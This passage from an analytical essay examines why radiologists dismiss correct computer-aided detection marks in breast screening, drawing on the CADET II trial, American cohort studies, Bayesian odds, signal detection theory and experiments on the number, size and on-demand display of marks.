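| Before the next screen | 7 of 16 (44%) |
| At the next screen | 31% |
| After the next screen, as an interval cancer | 5 of 7 (71%) |

The numbers in the lower rows are small, but the contrast with the first row is large. The original readers had recognized the first-row cancers without software, so most of those cancers must have been fairly easy to see.

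*Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions* (Gilbert, Astley and colleagues, 2008), the final paper on the project, reports that readers dismissed 22 (18%) of the 119 correctly marked cancers. A mark counted as correct only if it lay within the outline of the cancer and that spot showed at least minimal signs of disease in 1996, so marks on tissue that still looked normal were excluded.

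These readers had more preparation than the ones in Florence. They trained with CAD for two months, on practice sets in which the share of cancers fell from 25% to 5%, so that they would get used to dismissing false marks. The system drew larger marks where its confidence was higher. For masses, the readers dismissed 7 of 24 small correct marks but only 3 of 52 large ones. Calcifications showed no such pattern. The large marks may have persuaded readers, or the masses with large marks may have been ones that any reader would recognize.

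### The CADET II trial

The second British project, CADET II, tested CAD on women as they came for screening. According to NEJM Clinician, the researchers randomly assigned women to have their mammograms judged by one reader with CAD, by two readers, or by both methods. Screening found 227 cancers among 28,204 women. ecancer's *Study shows that computer-aided detection has a role to play* reports that one reader with CAD had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 96.9%, compared with 87.7% and 97.4% for two readers.

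An earlier prospective study in the British programme, by Khoo, Taylor and Given-Wilson, had a worse result for CAD. Alberdi and colleagues cite it as evidence that CAD helped less than a second reader.

Fiona Gilbert and her colleagues reviewed the 201 CADET II cancers for which they had a record of the CAD marks. AuntMinnie reported that the single reader using CAD had recalled 160 of these women. CAD had correctly marked the cancer in 16 of the 41 women whom the reader did not recall.

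| Type of lesion | Correctly marked | Dismissed |
|---|---|---|
| Mass | 117 | 6 (5%) |
| Microcalcifications | 48 | 5 (10%) |
| Distortion of the tissue | 7 | 4 (57%) |

The breakdown accounts for only 15 of the 16. It suggests that readers have particular trouble accepting a mark on a distortion, where there is no distinct lump or cluster of specks to confirm it. But with only seven such cancers, the 95% confidence interval for the 57% runs from about 18% to 90%.

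Subtlety is a better-supported explanation. The readers dismissed the marks on 12 of 31 subtle lesions (39%), and these made up three-quarters of the 16 dismissals. Breast density, lesion size, and the number and size of the marks made no clear difference. The result for mark size seems to conflict with the earlier finding on large marks, but 16 dismissals are too few to rule out an effect. Gilbert noted that readers seemed to behave inconsistently in a small proportion of cases.

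### How 9% and 71% fit together

Across the three rows of the table, CAD correctly marked 172 of the CADET II cancers, and the readers dismissed about 9% of these marks. In the Chicago study, the rate was 71%. The two rates have different denominators, so they don't show that British screening readers were far more receptive to CAD than American radiologists in a laboratory. The table lists the studies' rates in order.

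| Study | Correct marks included | Dismissed |
|---|---|---|
| CADET II | On all cancers with a record of the marks | 9% |
| British re-reading of 1996 mammograms | On cancers found in 1996 or later | 18% |
| Taylor's second experiment | On all cancers in a set that earlier readers had missed | 22% |
| Florence | On false-negative cancers that the same reader had missed without CAD | 69–75% |
| Chicago | Very probably on cancers that the same reader had missed without CAD | 71% |

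The row for Taylor's second experiment is the most useful for comparison, and it relies on a figure that Gilbert and colleagues cite. As in Chicago, clinical readers had previously missed every cancer in the set, but the readers in the experiment recalled 78% of the correctly marked cancers and dismissed only 22%. The denominator can explain this difference from Chicago, which the difficulty of the cancers can't easily account for. Taylor's readers found 78% of the cancers without CAD, and every correct mark on one of those cancers counts as accepted.

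A rough calculation shows that the CADET II readers could have been as dismissive as the radiologists in Chicago. If they too rejected 71% of the correct marks on cancers they had missed at first, their 16 dismissals would imply about 23 such marks, of which they accepted 7. The other 149 correct marks would have been on cancers they had already noticed. Without CAD, they would have recalled 153 of the 201 women (76%) and missed the other 24%. That is plausible, since the estimates cited earlier are that a single reader misses 16% to 31% of detectable cancers.

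The calculation doesn't prove that the two groups behaved alike, because the CADET II figures do not separate the cancers that readers had noticed themselves from those that the marks brought to their attention. The rate among the latter could be well below 71%, or above it. But the comparison does show that the 9% can't be used as evidence that readers usually act on CAD marks when they need them.

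The dismissal rate for the 1996 mammograms falls in between for a similar reason. The new readers dismissed a little under half of the correct marks on cancers that the original readers had missed. But another reader might have caught some of those cancers without a mark. The new readers also recalled 21 later cancers that had no correct mark, so they were spotting some of the earlier misses on their own. Readers who spotted a marked cancer on their own had no reason to dismiss the mark, which brings the rate below those from Chicago and Florence.

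### The large American cohorts

CAD was already in use across the United States by the time researchers worked this out. Three large studies compared mammography with and without CAD.

The first study, published in 2007, covered 429,345 mammograms from 43 facilities, seven of which adopted CAD during the study. At those seven, specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2% and the biopsy rate rose by 19.7%. Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but only 156 of the women screened with CAD had cancer, so the increase may have been due to chance. The second study, from 2011, covered 1.6 million film mammograms from 684,956 women. Yeager (2012) reports in *In CAD We Trust?* that specificity was again lower with CAD. The number of cancers detected did not improve with CAD, nor did the size, stage or lymph-node spread of invasive cancers.

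In 2015, Constance Lehman and colleagues compared 495,818 digital mammograms read with CAD with 129,807 read without it. They found no difference in sensitivity or specificity, according to The ASCO Post's *Study Finds No Improvement in Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography*, although CAD was associated with more diagnoses of ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form of cancer confined to the milk ducts. The news service HealthDay reported that the overall detection rate was 4.1 per 1,000 women with or without CAD. Lehman thought that a clinic might still want CAD if it saved the radiologist time, but that patients should not have to pay for it.

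These studies compared outcomes, so they cannot show how many correct marks the radiologists dismissed. But the laboratory figures give some idea of how much dismissal could matter. In Chicago, CAD correctly marked about half of the cancers that each radiologist missed. If the radiologists had acted on all of those marks, sensitivity would have risen from 58% to about 79%. It rose to 64%, so they lost nearly three-quarters of the possible gain by dismissing correct marks.

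The same reasoning applies to screening. Nishikawa's rule of thumb, which Yeager quotes, is that there are about four cancers per 1,000 women and a radiologist may miss one. If CAD marks half of the missed cancers and the radiologist acts on every mark, the number found rises from 3 to 3.5 per 1,000 (about 17%). If the radiologist dismisses 71% of those marks, it rises to only about 3.15 (5%).

A gain of 5% would be very hard to see, even in Lehman's data. The group without CAD had only about 530 detected cancers, at a rate of 4.1 per 1,000, so chance alone could produce a difference of roughly 10% in either direction. Dismissal could therefore by itself account for much of the disappointing result on cancer detection, even if it only made the benefit of CAD too small to detect in these cohorts.

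Dismissal of correct marks cannot explain why specificity fell in the first two cohorts. Specificity fell because radiologists acted on more false marks, although the same radiologist can accept too many false marks and also dismiss too many correct ones. Dismissal also cannot make CAD harmful, since a reader who rejects every mark does exactly as well as a reader without CAD. At least three other factors could explain the missing benefit, and all of them may have contributed.

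Nishikawa himself argued that the cancer detection rate is the wrong measure for studies of this kind. AuntMinnie reported an example he gave at a congress in Berlin in 2011. Suppose that 100 new cancers appear each year, and that radiologists find 80 of them that year and the other 20 the next. They then find 100 cancers every year, 80 new and 20 left over. If CAD reduces the misses to 10, they find 110 in the first year, 90 new and 20 left over from before. From the second year on, only 10 are left over, so the total returns to 100. Each year, 10 cancers are still found one year sooner than they would have been without CAD, but the detection rate is the same as before CAD was introduced.

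Nishikawa therefore preferred studies in which the same radiologist reads each mammogram before and after seeing the marks. Across seven of these, CAD raised sensitivity by 9.3% and recalls by 12.4%, much as in Chicago. His argument is sound for the detection rate. But he also pointed out that if CAD finds cancers earlier, those cancers should be smaller or less advanced. The 2011 cohort study found no such change in invasive cancers. The additional in situ cancers in Lehman's study fit Nishikawa's argument better.

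A weakness in the before-and-after studies suggests a second explanation. A radiologist who knows that CAD will follow may hurry through the first reading and miss cancers that a normal, careful reading would have found. If the radiologist then finds them with CAD, the study overstates CAD's benefit. In a clinic, CAD would partly make up for carelessness that its use encouraged, and the total number of cancers found may not change. Nishikawa acknowledged this possibility and the opposite one, that radiologists in a study read more carefully at first because they don't want colleagues to see how much they miss.

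The third explanation is that radiologists dropped findings that CAD had not marked. They were not supposed to do this, but there is good evidence that they did. In an experiment by Taplin and colleagues, described by HealthDay, 19 radiologists read 341 mammograms with and without CAD. They were less likely to recommend further tests for a visible lesion when CAD left it unmarked than when they saw such a lesion without using CAD. CAD did not improve their sensitivity. In Florence, the radiologists suspected cancer in 77 of 304 readings of the unmarked cancers without CAD, but in only 31 with the CAD printouts. Ciatto and colleagues left these losses out of their main results because they assumed that radiologists would use CAD only to add recalls.

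In Alberdi's reanalysis, CAD had correctly marked 48 of the 82 cancerous areas. With CAD, readers were 2.0 percentage points more likely to call those areas suspicious, but 3.7 points less likely to call the other 34 suspicious. The average change over all 82 was a drop of 0.4 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. If readers had acted on more of the correct marks, the gain would have been larger and CAD would have improved detection overall, but they were also missing cancers with CAD that they could find without it.

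## Why most marks are rightly dismissed

The radiologists in Freer and Ulissey's study rejected more than 97% of CAD marks, and nearly all of those rejections were correct. A mark on a missed cancer appears among thousands of marks on healthy tissue. Whether dismissing it is reasonable depends on how likely a mark is to be correct and how sure a reader should be before recalling a woman.

### The odds for an average mark

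Bayes' rule shows how far new evidence should change a probability. It is simplest in terms of odds, here the number of cases with cancer for each case without it:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how often the evidence appears when cancer is present, divided by how often it appears when cancer is absent. If software flags 80% of examinations with cancer and 10% of those without, a flag has a likelihood ratio of 8. For individual marks, the divisor is the average number of false marks per examination, which can exceed one.

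Suppose that 6 of 1,000 screened women have cancer, and that a first-generation system marks 5 of the 6 cancers and makes two false marks per examination. The system then makes 5 correct marks and about 2,000 false ones, so the odds that any one mark is correct are about 1 to 400.

A mark is less likely to lie on a cancer than a woman is to have one, because nearly every woman's mammogram has marks, usually more than one, and at most one or two of them can lie on a cancer.

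### After the reader has judged the mammogram normal

Most of those five correct marks lie on cancers the reader has already found. The marks that could change a decision are on examinations the reader has judged normal, where few cancers remain.

*National Performance Benchmarks for Screening Digital Breast Tomosynthesis* (Onega, Kerlikowske and Lee, 2023) reports results for 1.8 million ordinary digital mammograms from American community practice. Radiologists recalled 10.3% of the women. Per 1,000 examinations, they found 5.3 cancers and missed 0.8, where a miss was a cancer diagnosed within a year of a normal result. The probability of cancer was therefore 6.1 in 1,000, or about 0.6%, before the reading and 0.8 in 897, or about 0.09%, after a normal one. The reader's own judgement had cut it to about a seventh.

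Of 10,000 such women, readers would pass about 8,970 as normal, and 8 of these would have cancer. In the Chicago and Florence experiments, CAD marked roughly half of the cancers that readers had missed, so it might mark 4 of the 8. It would also make about 17,900 false marks in this group, so the odds that a mark is correct would be about 1 to 4,500.

Radiology Today gives a less extreme figure of about 2,000 false marks for each mark that finds a cancer, and Diagnostic Imaging reports a similar estimate from the 2007 cohort study. That ratio fits Nishikawa's rule of thumb of one missed cancer per 1,000 women only if CAD marks every missed cancer. If it marks half of them, the ratio is 4,000 to 1.

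The estimate of 1 to 4,500 may be somewhat pessimistic. Most American clinics were already using CAD, so the 0.8 figure leaves out any cancers that a mark had helped to find, and a one-year follow-up leaves out slow-growing cancers. But even if there were twice as many missed cancers, only about one mark in 2,200 would be correct.

### With fewer false marks

Google's system made 0.12 false marks per examination in the study by Warren and colleagues. At that rate there would be about 1,080 false marks, and if the system too marked 4 of the 8 missed cancers, the odds would be 1 to 270. Half may be too high, since Lunit's software correctly marked only a third of the interval cancers studied by Bahl and colleagues. If Google's system marked a third, the odds would be about 1 to 400, the same as for an average mark from first-generation CAD on any mammogram.

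Some recent systems make many more false marks. The FDA's 2021 summary for Transpara 1.7.0, reproduced by Innolitics, lists 0.11 false marks per image for calcifications and 0.02 to 0.17 for soft-tissue lesions, depending on the threshold. Over four images, that is 0.5 to 1.1 per examination. cmAssist made 3.9 per mammogram, according to *Evaluation of an Artificial Intelligence System for Detection of Invasive Lobular Carcinoma* (2023), more than most of the older systems made.

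The threshold matters as much as the product. The FDA summary for Transpara 2.1.0 reports a sensitivity of 95.2% at 80% specificity, a setting between the two described earlier. If 6 in 1,000 women have cancer, the odds of cancer in a flagged examination would be about 1 to 51 at the loosest setting, 1 to 35 at the middle one and 1 to 6 at the strictest.

These odds are for all women, and the sensitivities include cancers that any reader would find. If the strictest setting flags a third of the cancers that the reader has missed and 3% of healthy women, the odds that a flag marks a cancer after a normal reading are only about 1 to 100. *Enhancing Early Detection of Contralateral Breast Cancer in Breast Cancer Survivors* (2026) reports that another current system, tested in women who had already had breast cancer, flagged 59.7% of new cancers in the other breast and 6.2% of cancer-free examinations.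 This likelihood ratio of about 10 would also give odds near 1 to 100 if it held for missed cancers.

The case for dismissing most marks is stronger when the software and the radiologist miss the same cancers, because software that finds only cancers the radiologist has already found can add only false alarms. *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics* (Mastrianni, Fan and colleagues, 2026) analyses a "rule-in" arrangement, in which a positive result from the software is enough for a recall. It shows that this arrangement works better when the software and the radiologist agree less about women with cancer and more about women without it.

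### The recall threshold

No reader waits until cancer is more likely than not before recalling a woman. The recall threshold is the lowest probability of cancer at which a recall is worth its cost. If *p* is the probability of cancer, *B* the benefit of recalling a woman who has it and *C* the harm of recalling one who doesn't, a recall is worthwhile when

*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

which is the same as saying that the odds of cancer must exceed *C*/*B*. Someone who would accept 30 false recalls to find one more cancer has a threshold of 1 to 30, or about 3%.

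Screening programmes rarely state such a number, but their readers' decisions imply one. In *Finding the optimal recall rate in breast cancer screening*, van der Waal, Abbey and colleagues (2026) asked 21 Dutch radiologists to rate, during their normal work, how suspicious each mammogram looked. The radiologists used a tablet scale from −100 to 100, and anything they wanted to recall had to score above zero. The team then checked which women were diagnosed with cancer within two years. With 40,829 ratings, it could estimate what would have happened if the radiologists had recalled slightly more or fewer women.

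The radiologists wanted to recall 2.26% of the examinations, and about a quarter of those were from women with cancer. The threshold for recall depends on the least suspicious cases they still chose to recall, so this average is a poor guide to it. Recalling 5 more women per 1,000 would have found only 0.14 more cancers, or one for every 36 extra recalls. Recalling 5 fewer would have missed 0.27 cancers, or one for every 19 recalls avoided. The Dutch threshold is therefore somewhere between a 3% and 5% chance of cancer. Van der Waal and colleagues consider the present balance about right, although they would accept a small increase in recalls.

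American readers have a lower threshold for recall. In Onega and colleagues' figures, recalled women had an average 5% chance of cancer, so the chance in the least suspicious cases must have been much lower. Two American studies that van der Waal's team cites recommend recall rates of 7% to 9% and 12% to 14%, several times the Dutch rate.

By any of these standards, a mark is weak grounds for recall. When a radiologist has read an examination as normal, a mark from first-generation CAD has about a 0.02% chance of being correct, less than a hundredth of the Dutch radiologists' threshold. For a system that makes 0.12 false marks per examination, the chance is about 0.4%, roughly a tenth of that threshold.

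### What a second look has to add

A reader's second look at a marked spot provides further evidence, with its own likelihood ratio. The ratio is the share of correct marks that the reader acts on, divided by the share of false marks that they act on. If a reader acts on 30% of both, the second look adds no information, and the women recalled because of marks are no more likely to have cancer than if the reader had picked marks at random. This reader would do best to dismiss every mark.

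A mark becomes useful when the second look raises the odds of cancer enough to reach the recall threshold. The table shows the factor by which the odds must increase for three thresholds. The 1% threshold is a guess at a lenient American one.

| Marks on examinations judged normal | Odds that a mark is correct | 1% threshold | 3% threshold | 5% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-generation CAD | 1 to 4,500 | 45 | 140 | 240 |
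| 0.12 false marks per examination | 1 to 270 | 3 | 8 | 14 |

The Florence results give some idea of how well readers do with CAD. Radiologists working without CAD passed women with cancer as normal in 399 readings, and 58 of these (15%) became recalls with CAD. They correctly passed healthy women in 1,404 readings, and 118 of these (8%) became recalls. These counts come from the totals that Ciatto and colleagues report. Together, the mark and the second look were only 1.7 times as likely to produce a recall for a woman with cancer as for a healthy one. If the same ratio held in American screening, it would raise the odds of cancer after a normal reading from about 1:1,100 to 1:650, which is far too low to justify the recalls.

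Clinical results vary widely. The 2007 cohort study estimated 156 false recalls and 14 unnecessary biopsies for each additional woman diagnosed because of CAD, according to Diagnostic Imaging. Freer and Ulissey's result was far better. Based on the recall rates that Nover and colleagues cite, CAD led to about 155 extra recalls and the detection of 8 extra cancers, or one cancer for every 19 extra recalls. That yield would be acceptable even to the Dutch radiologists. Hurried first readings may have inflated the benefit, but the result suggests that a selective reader can use even first-generation marks well.

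### Discrimination and criterion

In signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions made on uncertain evidence, a reader may dismiss many correct marks for two reasons that cannot be distinguished from the dismissal rate alone. The reader may have poor discrimination, meaning they have trouble telling cancers from harmless spots, or a strict criterion, meaning a spot must look very suspicious before they act on it. With a looser criterion, the same reader would accept more correct marks and more false ones.

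A common measure of discrimination is the probability that a randomly chosen cancer looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless spot. A reader who guesses scores 50%, and a perfect one scores 100%. The Dutch radiologists scored 91% on whole mammograms, but that score includes easy cancers. They would presumably do worse on spots they had already passed over.

The next table shows the share of correct marks a reader would dismiss with the best possible criterion for a 3% recall threshold. It uses the odds from the previous table and the standard model, in which suspicion follows bell curves of equal width for cancers and harmless spots.

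| Chance that a cancer looks worse than a harmless spot | First-generation CAD: correct marks dismissed | 0.12 false marks per examination: correct marks dismissed |
|---|---|---|
| 76% | almost 100% | 95% |
| 92% | 93% | 52% |
| 98% | 56% | 21% |

Even a reader whose second look is as accurate as the Dutch radiologists' first look should dismiss more than 90% of correct marks from first-generation CAD. With a 1% threshold, the figure would still be 82%. The choice of model changes the exact percentages but not the pattern. When correct marks are this rare, a criterion strict enough to reject the false ones also rejects most of the correct ones. With fewer false marks, the same reader could relax the criterion and catch many more of the marked cancers.

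This argument holds in the clinic but not in the laboratory, where cancer was common. In the Chicago experiment, the mammograms that the average radiologist passed as normal without CAD had about 14 correct marks and roughly 370 false ones. The odds that a mark was correct were about 1 to 26, close to the Dutch recall threshold even before the radiologist took a second look. Even a reader with the lowest discrimination in the table, 76%, should have acted on more than half of the correct marks, but the radiologists acted on 29%.

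The Chicago radiologists may have kept the threshold they learned in the clinic, where cancer is rarer than it was in the study. Mastrianni and colleagues note that a reader's threshold varies with the prevalence of disease and with the costs and benefits the reader has in mind. But the radiologists recalled about a third of the healthy women before they saw any marks, so they were hardly strict about their own findings. The rarity of cancer in the clinic is probably not the whole reason they dismissed so many correct marks.

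### Whether radiologists know the odds

Radiologists can learn a sensible threshold for acting on marks from experience, without calculating a probability. But those who badly misjudge what a CAD result means may act on too many marks or too few.

*How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology?* (Branch, Williams and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment with 28 radiologists at two annual meetings of the Radiological Society of North America. In each of 20 trials, they read on a screen how common cancer was in a group of women, how often an imaginary CAD system detected it, how often the system raised a false alarm, and whether it had called one woman's mammogram positive or negative. Without seeing the mammogram, they then moved a slider to show how likely they thought she was to have cancer.

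The researchers varied the numbers from trial to trial. Cancer affected either 0.5% or 5% of the women, the system caught 95% or 100% of cancers, and its false-alarm rate ranged from 5% to 95%. Each number also appeared as a count, such as 5 in 1,000, because some people find counts easier to reason with. In every case, Bayes' rule gives the chance that a woman with a positive result has cancer. If 0.5% of women have cancer and the system catches every cancer but also flags half of the healthy women, that chance is 1%.

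On average, the radiologists' answers were 30 percentage points too high. Individual errors ranged from 42 points too low to 100 points too high. Their answers did not change significantly with how common cancer was, although they should have changed a lot. They took the false-alarm rate into account when the result was positive but not when it was negative. Some gave a probability of cancer above zero even after a negative result from a system that never missed a cancer, when the correct answer was zero.

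People often ignore how common a condition is when they judge a test result, an error known as base-rate neglect. Branch and colleagues found that this error contributed to the mistakes but did not fully explain them. Confusing the chance of cancer after a positive result with the chance of a positive result in someone with cancer did not fully explain them either.

Radiologists normally decide on recalls and don't estimate probabilities, so the team gave both tasks to 25 people without medical training. Their estimates were 37 points too high on average. They chose to recall the woman in 83% of trials with a positive CAD result and 38% of those with a negative one. Their decisions tended to follow their estimates. The radiologists did not do the recall task, so it is uncertain whether their decisions would follow their estimates too.

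Overestimating the chance of cancer after a positive CAD result should lead radiologists to recall too many women, so these errors don't explain why they reject nearly all marks in the clinic. One likely reason for the difference is that the experiment described an unfamiliar system in numbers, whereas radiologists who use CAD every day see thousands of false marks. They can learn from that experience that a mark is usually false and still be unable to calculate the probability from numbers.

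The experiment also differed from real reading in ways that limit what it can show. Only three of the 28 radiologists specialized in mammography, and the CAD result applied to the whole mammogram rather than a specific spot. The lowest cancer rate in the experiment, 0.5%, was more than five times the rate among mammograms that a reader has judged normal. Branch and colleagues suggest training radiologists to interpret CAD results and having the software display the probability of cancer for each mammogram. For a reader who has already judged a mammogram normal, that probability would be far too high unless the software took the reader's judgement into account.

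### Cancers lost to reasonable dismissals

In a 2004 study by Ikeda and colleagues, CAD marked 72 of 172 findings that later became cancer. Of the 172 findings, 137 looked non-specific, normal or benign, and CAD marked 41 of these. The researchers concluded that a radiologist who does not act on such a mark still meets a reasonable standard of care.

But a decision can meet that standard and still miss a cancer that another reader would have caught. Five radiologists had reviewed the 172 findings. CAD marked 72 of them, and for 48 of those, at least one radiologist would have recalled the woman for further tests.

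The model behind the table gives a rough idea of how much readers could gain by judging marks more accurately. Among 10,000 screened women, first-generation CAD correctly marks about 4 cancers that the reader has missed. A reader who can tell a cancer from a harmless spot 92% of the time, and who sets the best criterion, catches about 0.3 of the 4 and makes 5 false recalls. At 98%, the reader catches about 1.8 and makes 15 false recalls. If the software makes only 0.12 false marks per examination, the same improvement in accuracy raises the number of cancers caught from 1.9 to 3.1 and reduces false recalls from about 21 to 15. All of these readers use the same recall threshold and dismiss only marks that look too unlikely to be cancer, but those who are worse at telling cancers from harmless spots dismiss more of the correctly marked cancers.

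## Experiments on the number and accuracy of marks

If readers adjust to the odds that a mark is correct, cutting the number of false marks should lead them to accept more of the correct ones, as in the model above. Real readers might instead keep the same criterion whatever the software does, or stop looking at marks once too many have been false.

To test whether false marks lead readers to dismiss correct ones, researchers would have to show readers the same cancers with the same correct marks and change only the false marks. Comparing separate studies is a poor substitute because other things differ too. Radiologists in Chicago and Florence dismissed similar shares of the marks that could have helped them, although CAD made more marks in Florence, but the cancers, readers and software were also different. Most experiments on marks have changed something else, such as their size or when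 they appear, so their results are only indirect evidence.

### What research on alarms predicts

People respond less often and more slowly to an alarm that is usually false, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. This can be sensible, for the Bayesian reasons already given, but it can go further than the odds justify if people stop checking alarms that would take only a moment to check. Rayo, Kowalczyk and colleagues (2015) list high false-alarm rates, interruptions and uncertainty about what triggered the alert among the reasons why clinicians often disregard alerts in electronic health records.

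In laboratory tasks, some people respond to alarms about as often as the alarms are correct, which psychologists call probability matching. If 30% of alarms are correct, they respond to about 30% of all alarms, true and false alike. Radiologists don't seem to treat CAD this way. About one in 400 first-generation marks is correct, so a radiologist who matched that rate would act on 0.25% of marks. The radiologists in Freer and Ulissey's study acted on 2.6%, about ten times that share.

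Radiologists can also inspect the marked spot before they decide, so they should respond differently to correct and false marks. When Gilbert and colleagues had new readers use CAD to judge mammograms from 1996, the readers recalled 82% of the women with a correctly marked cancer, but only 7% of the healthy women with a mark anywhere. Much of this gap must come from cancers that the readers would have noticed without CAD. The gap was much smaller in Florence, where the figures covered only women whom the radiologists had first judged normal.

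Alarm researchers also distinguish compliance, which is acting when an alarm sounds, from reliance, which is taking no action while it is silent. Radiologists comply too little when they dismiss a correct mark, and rely too much when they drop a suspicious finding because CAD did not mark it. Missed targets mainly reduce reliance, and false alarms mainly reduce compliance but can also reduce reliance.

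A radiologist can act on too few of CAD's marks and still rely too much on the absence of a mark. In Taplin's experiment, radiologists pursued fewer of the lesions that CAD left unmarked, which is evidence about the second problem. Patient Care Online's *Mammograms meaning radiologists reign over computer* reports Taplin's conclusion that "it is hard to ignore the technology", but this doesn't mean that radiologists take the marks seriously.

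### Adding false marks to the same mammograms

Poller, Zheng and colleagues used nearly the right design. They displayed 120 mammograms, with 57 masses and 38 clusters of microcalcifications, in five ways. One had no marks, and the other four combined a CAD sensitivity of 90% or 50% with an average of 0.5 or 2 false marks per image. On a four-image examination, these rates would produce two false marks, which is typical of first-generation CAD, or eight, about twice as many as cmAssist made.

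A single radiologist read the mammograms, ignored every marked region and reported only suspicious spots in the unmarked areas. The radiologist found fewer of the unmarked abnormalities when the images had more false marks, perhaps because the marks drew the eye or interrupted the search even though the radiologist was ignoring them. The experiment provides no evidence about the dismissal of correct marks, since its design required the radiologist to dismiss every mark, and one radiologist is too few to show how others would react.

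Branch and colleagues varied the false-alarm rate far more widely in their experiment with an imaginary CAD system. If 5% of women have cancer and the system catches every case, raising the false-alarm rate from 5% to 95% cuts the chance of cancer after a positive result from 51% to 5%. As described above, the radiologists took the rate into account after a positive result. The recall decisions of participants without medical training also varied with the rate, most clearly after negative results.

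This is good evidence that people can change how much weight they give a CAD result when someone tells them how often it is wrong. But nobody in the experiment could take a second look at a mammogram. Radiologists who use CAD every day must also work out its error rate from experience, and they rarely learn which of the marks they dismissed were correct.

In *Computer-aided detection schemes*, Zheng, Leader and colleagues (2004) ran a CAD program on 500 cases, 300 of them with a malignant mass, and limited the number of regions it could mark in each case. The limit removed a larger share of the false marks than of the correct ones. No radiologists took part, so the experiment shows only that a designer could increase the proportion of correct marks shown to readers. Transpara has a limit of this kind, a maximum of two marks per view.

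### Several marks on one mammogram

Readers who ignored false marks would presumably spend no extra time on a mammogram with many of them. Tamara Miner Haygood and her colleagues at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas suspected that they read this way themselves. They expected radiologists to disregard marks selectively when there were many, and they tested this on their department's records.

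In *Interpretation time for screening mammography*, Schwartz, Hillis and colleagues (2020) measured reading times for 1,832 mammograms, each read by one of ten radiologists in ordinary practice. R2's ImageChecker had made a median of two marks per mammogram, with none on 22% of the mammograms and 17 on one. Reading time was the interval between one signed report and the next. To avoid interruptions, the team used only weekend sessions, when a radiologist usually works alone and can go home after reading the last mammogram.

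Each additional mark lengthened the reading by 4.35% (95% confidence interval 2.8% to 5.9%). If a mammogram without marks takes 120 seconds to read, one with a single mark would take about 125 seconds and one with eight marks about 169. The estimate adjusts for breast density, the number of images and the radiologist's final assessment. The team found no levelling-off at higher numbers of marks, although few mammograms had enough marks to test this well. An earlier analysis of the same data had found no effect of the marks on reading time, because it tested each radiologist separately and had too little statistical power.

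Other studies also found that marks add reading time. Tchou and colleagues, cited by Schwartz and colleagues, watched radiologists at work and found that reviewing the CAD images added 19% to reading time, and that more marks took longer to review. In the British study by Khoo and colleagues, a reading took 25 seconds without CAD and 45 seconds with it.

These results make it unlikely that radiologists routinely skip the marks, but they do not show how carefully radiologists look at them or what they decide. Five seconds may be enough to recognize a harmless blood vessel but not to reconsider a faint distortion. Some of the extra time may also be due to the mammogram itself, because software tends to make more marks on mammograms that are complicated to read.

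First-generation CAD makes about 4,500 false marks for each correct mark on a cancer that the reader has missed, by the earlier estimate. At five seconds each, checking those false marks would take a radiologist more than six hours for each mark that could prevent a miss. With 0.12 false marks per examination, the ratio is 270 to 1 and the time is about 23 minutes. A radiologist in a hurry therefore has a strong incentive to look only briefly at each mark, even if they don't distrust the software.

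If readers look at marks only briefly, they should dismiss correct marks more often on mammograms with many marks. AuntMinnie's *Why are correct CAD marks ignored?* reports that Gilbert and her colleagues found no obvious pattern in the 16 dismissals in CADET II, but 16 cases are too few to rule one out. Suppose that half of the correctly marked cancers were on mammograms with many marks, and that readers dismissed correct marks on those twice as often. The expected split would be about 11 dismissals on those mammograms and 5 on the others. Even if the number of marks made no difference, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in five.

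CADET II also does not settle the question because all its readers used the same software, so it compared mammograms that happened to have more or fewer marks. A reader's opinion of CAD presumably forms over thousands of examinations, and someone who has learned that marks are nearly always false may distrust a lone mark as much as one among six. The software's overall false-mark rate could then strongly affect dismissals even if the number of marks on a particular mammogram made no difference. Detecting such an effect would require readers who had worked for some time with each of two systems, or with the same system at two thresholds.

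### Larger and emphasized marks

A system can also indicate which of its marks deserve more attention. The re-reading of 1996 mammograms used larger marks for this purpose, and readers accepted more of them on cancerous masses. The results for healthy women, whose marks were all false, help explain the effect of mark size.

| Type and size of the largest mark | Healthy women with such a mark | Recalled |
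|---|---|---|
| Mass, small | 275 | 14 (5%) |
| Mass, large | 197 | 19 (10%) |
| Calcifications only, small | 72 | 2 (3%) |
| Calcifications only, large | 11 | 5 (45%) |

Readers recalled more healthy women when the marks were large, so they were more willing to accept large marks, both false and correct. In signal detection theory, this may mean that a large mark loosens the reader's criterion for that spot, which is worthwhile only if large marks are more likely to be correct.

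Large marks were more common among correct marks than among marks on healthy women's mammograms, though the difference was modest for masses. They made up 68% of the correct marks on masses and 42% of the mass marks in healthy women, compared with 58% and 13% for calcifications. Size was therefore a better guide for calcifications, yet readers dismissed 6 of the 19 large correct marks on calcifications and 3 of the 14 small ones. Gilbert and colleagues suggest that readers may have recalled women with calcifications regardless of mark size because they believed such findings needed a biopsy. With so few marks, chance could also have hidden a real difference in how often readers dismissed large and small ones.

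An earlier version of ImageChecker circled the marks to which it assigned the highest confidence, and Taylor and colleagues found that readers were more likely to respond to those. As with the larger marks, this may be because the lesions were easier to recognize. Neither team randomly assigned large and small marks to the same set of lesions, which could have separated the effect of the mark from that of the lesion.

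### Marks that appear only on request

Researchers at Radboud University in the Netherlands hid most false marks without changing the detection software. In their system, a reader clicks on a spot that looks suspicious. If the software has also marked that spot, the outline of the finding appears with a score for how suspicious it is. All other marks stay hidden, so the reader never has to deal with a false mark on tissue that looked fine. However, the system also can't help the reader find a cancer they missed.

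Hupse, Samulski and colleagues (2013) compared this system with ordinary marks in *Computer-aided Detection of Masses at Mammography*. Nine screening radiologists and three residents read 200 examinations twice, once with each kind of CAD. The set included 80 cancers, 17 of which the original screening readers had missed. In the sessions with ordinary marks, the readers recorded their findings before and after the marks appeared, so the study also measured their performance without CAD.

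The team scored readers by the share of cancers they located correctly, averaged over the thresholds at which they would wrongly suspect no more than 20% of the cancer-free cases. The score was 0.57 without CAD and did not change with ordinary marks. It was 0.62 with marks on request, a statistically significant improvement. AuntMinnieEurope's *Using CAD 'on demand' may be more effective than prompts* gives the sensitivities as 84% with ordinary marks and 91% with marks on request, or 67 and 73 of the 80 cancers.

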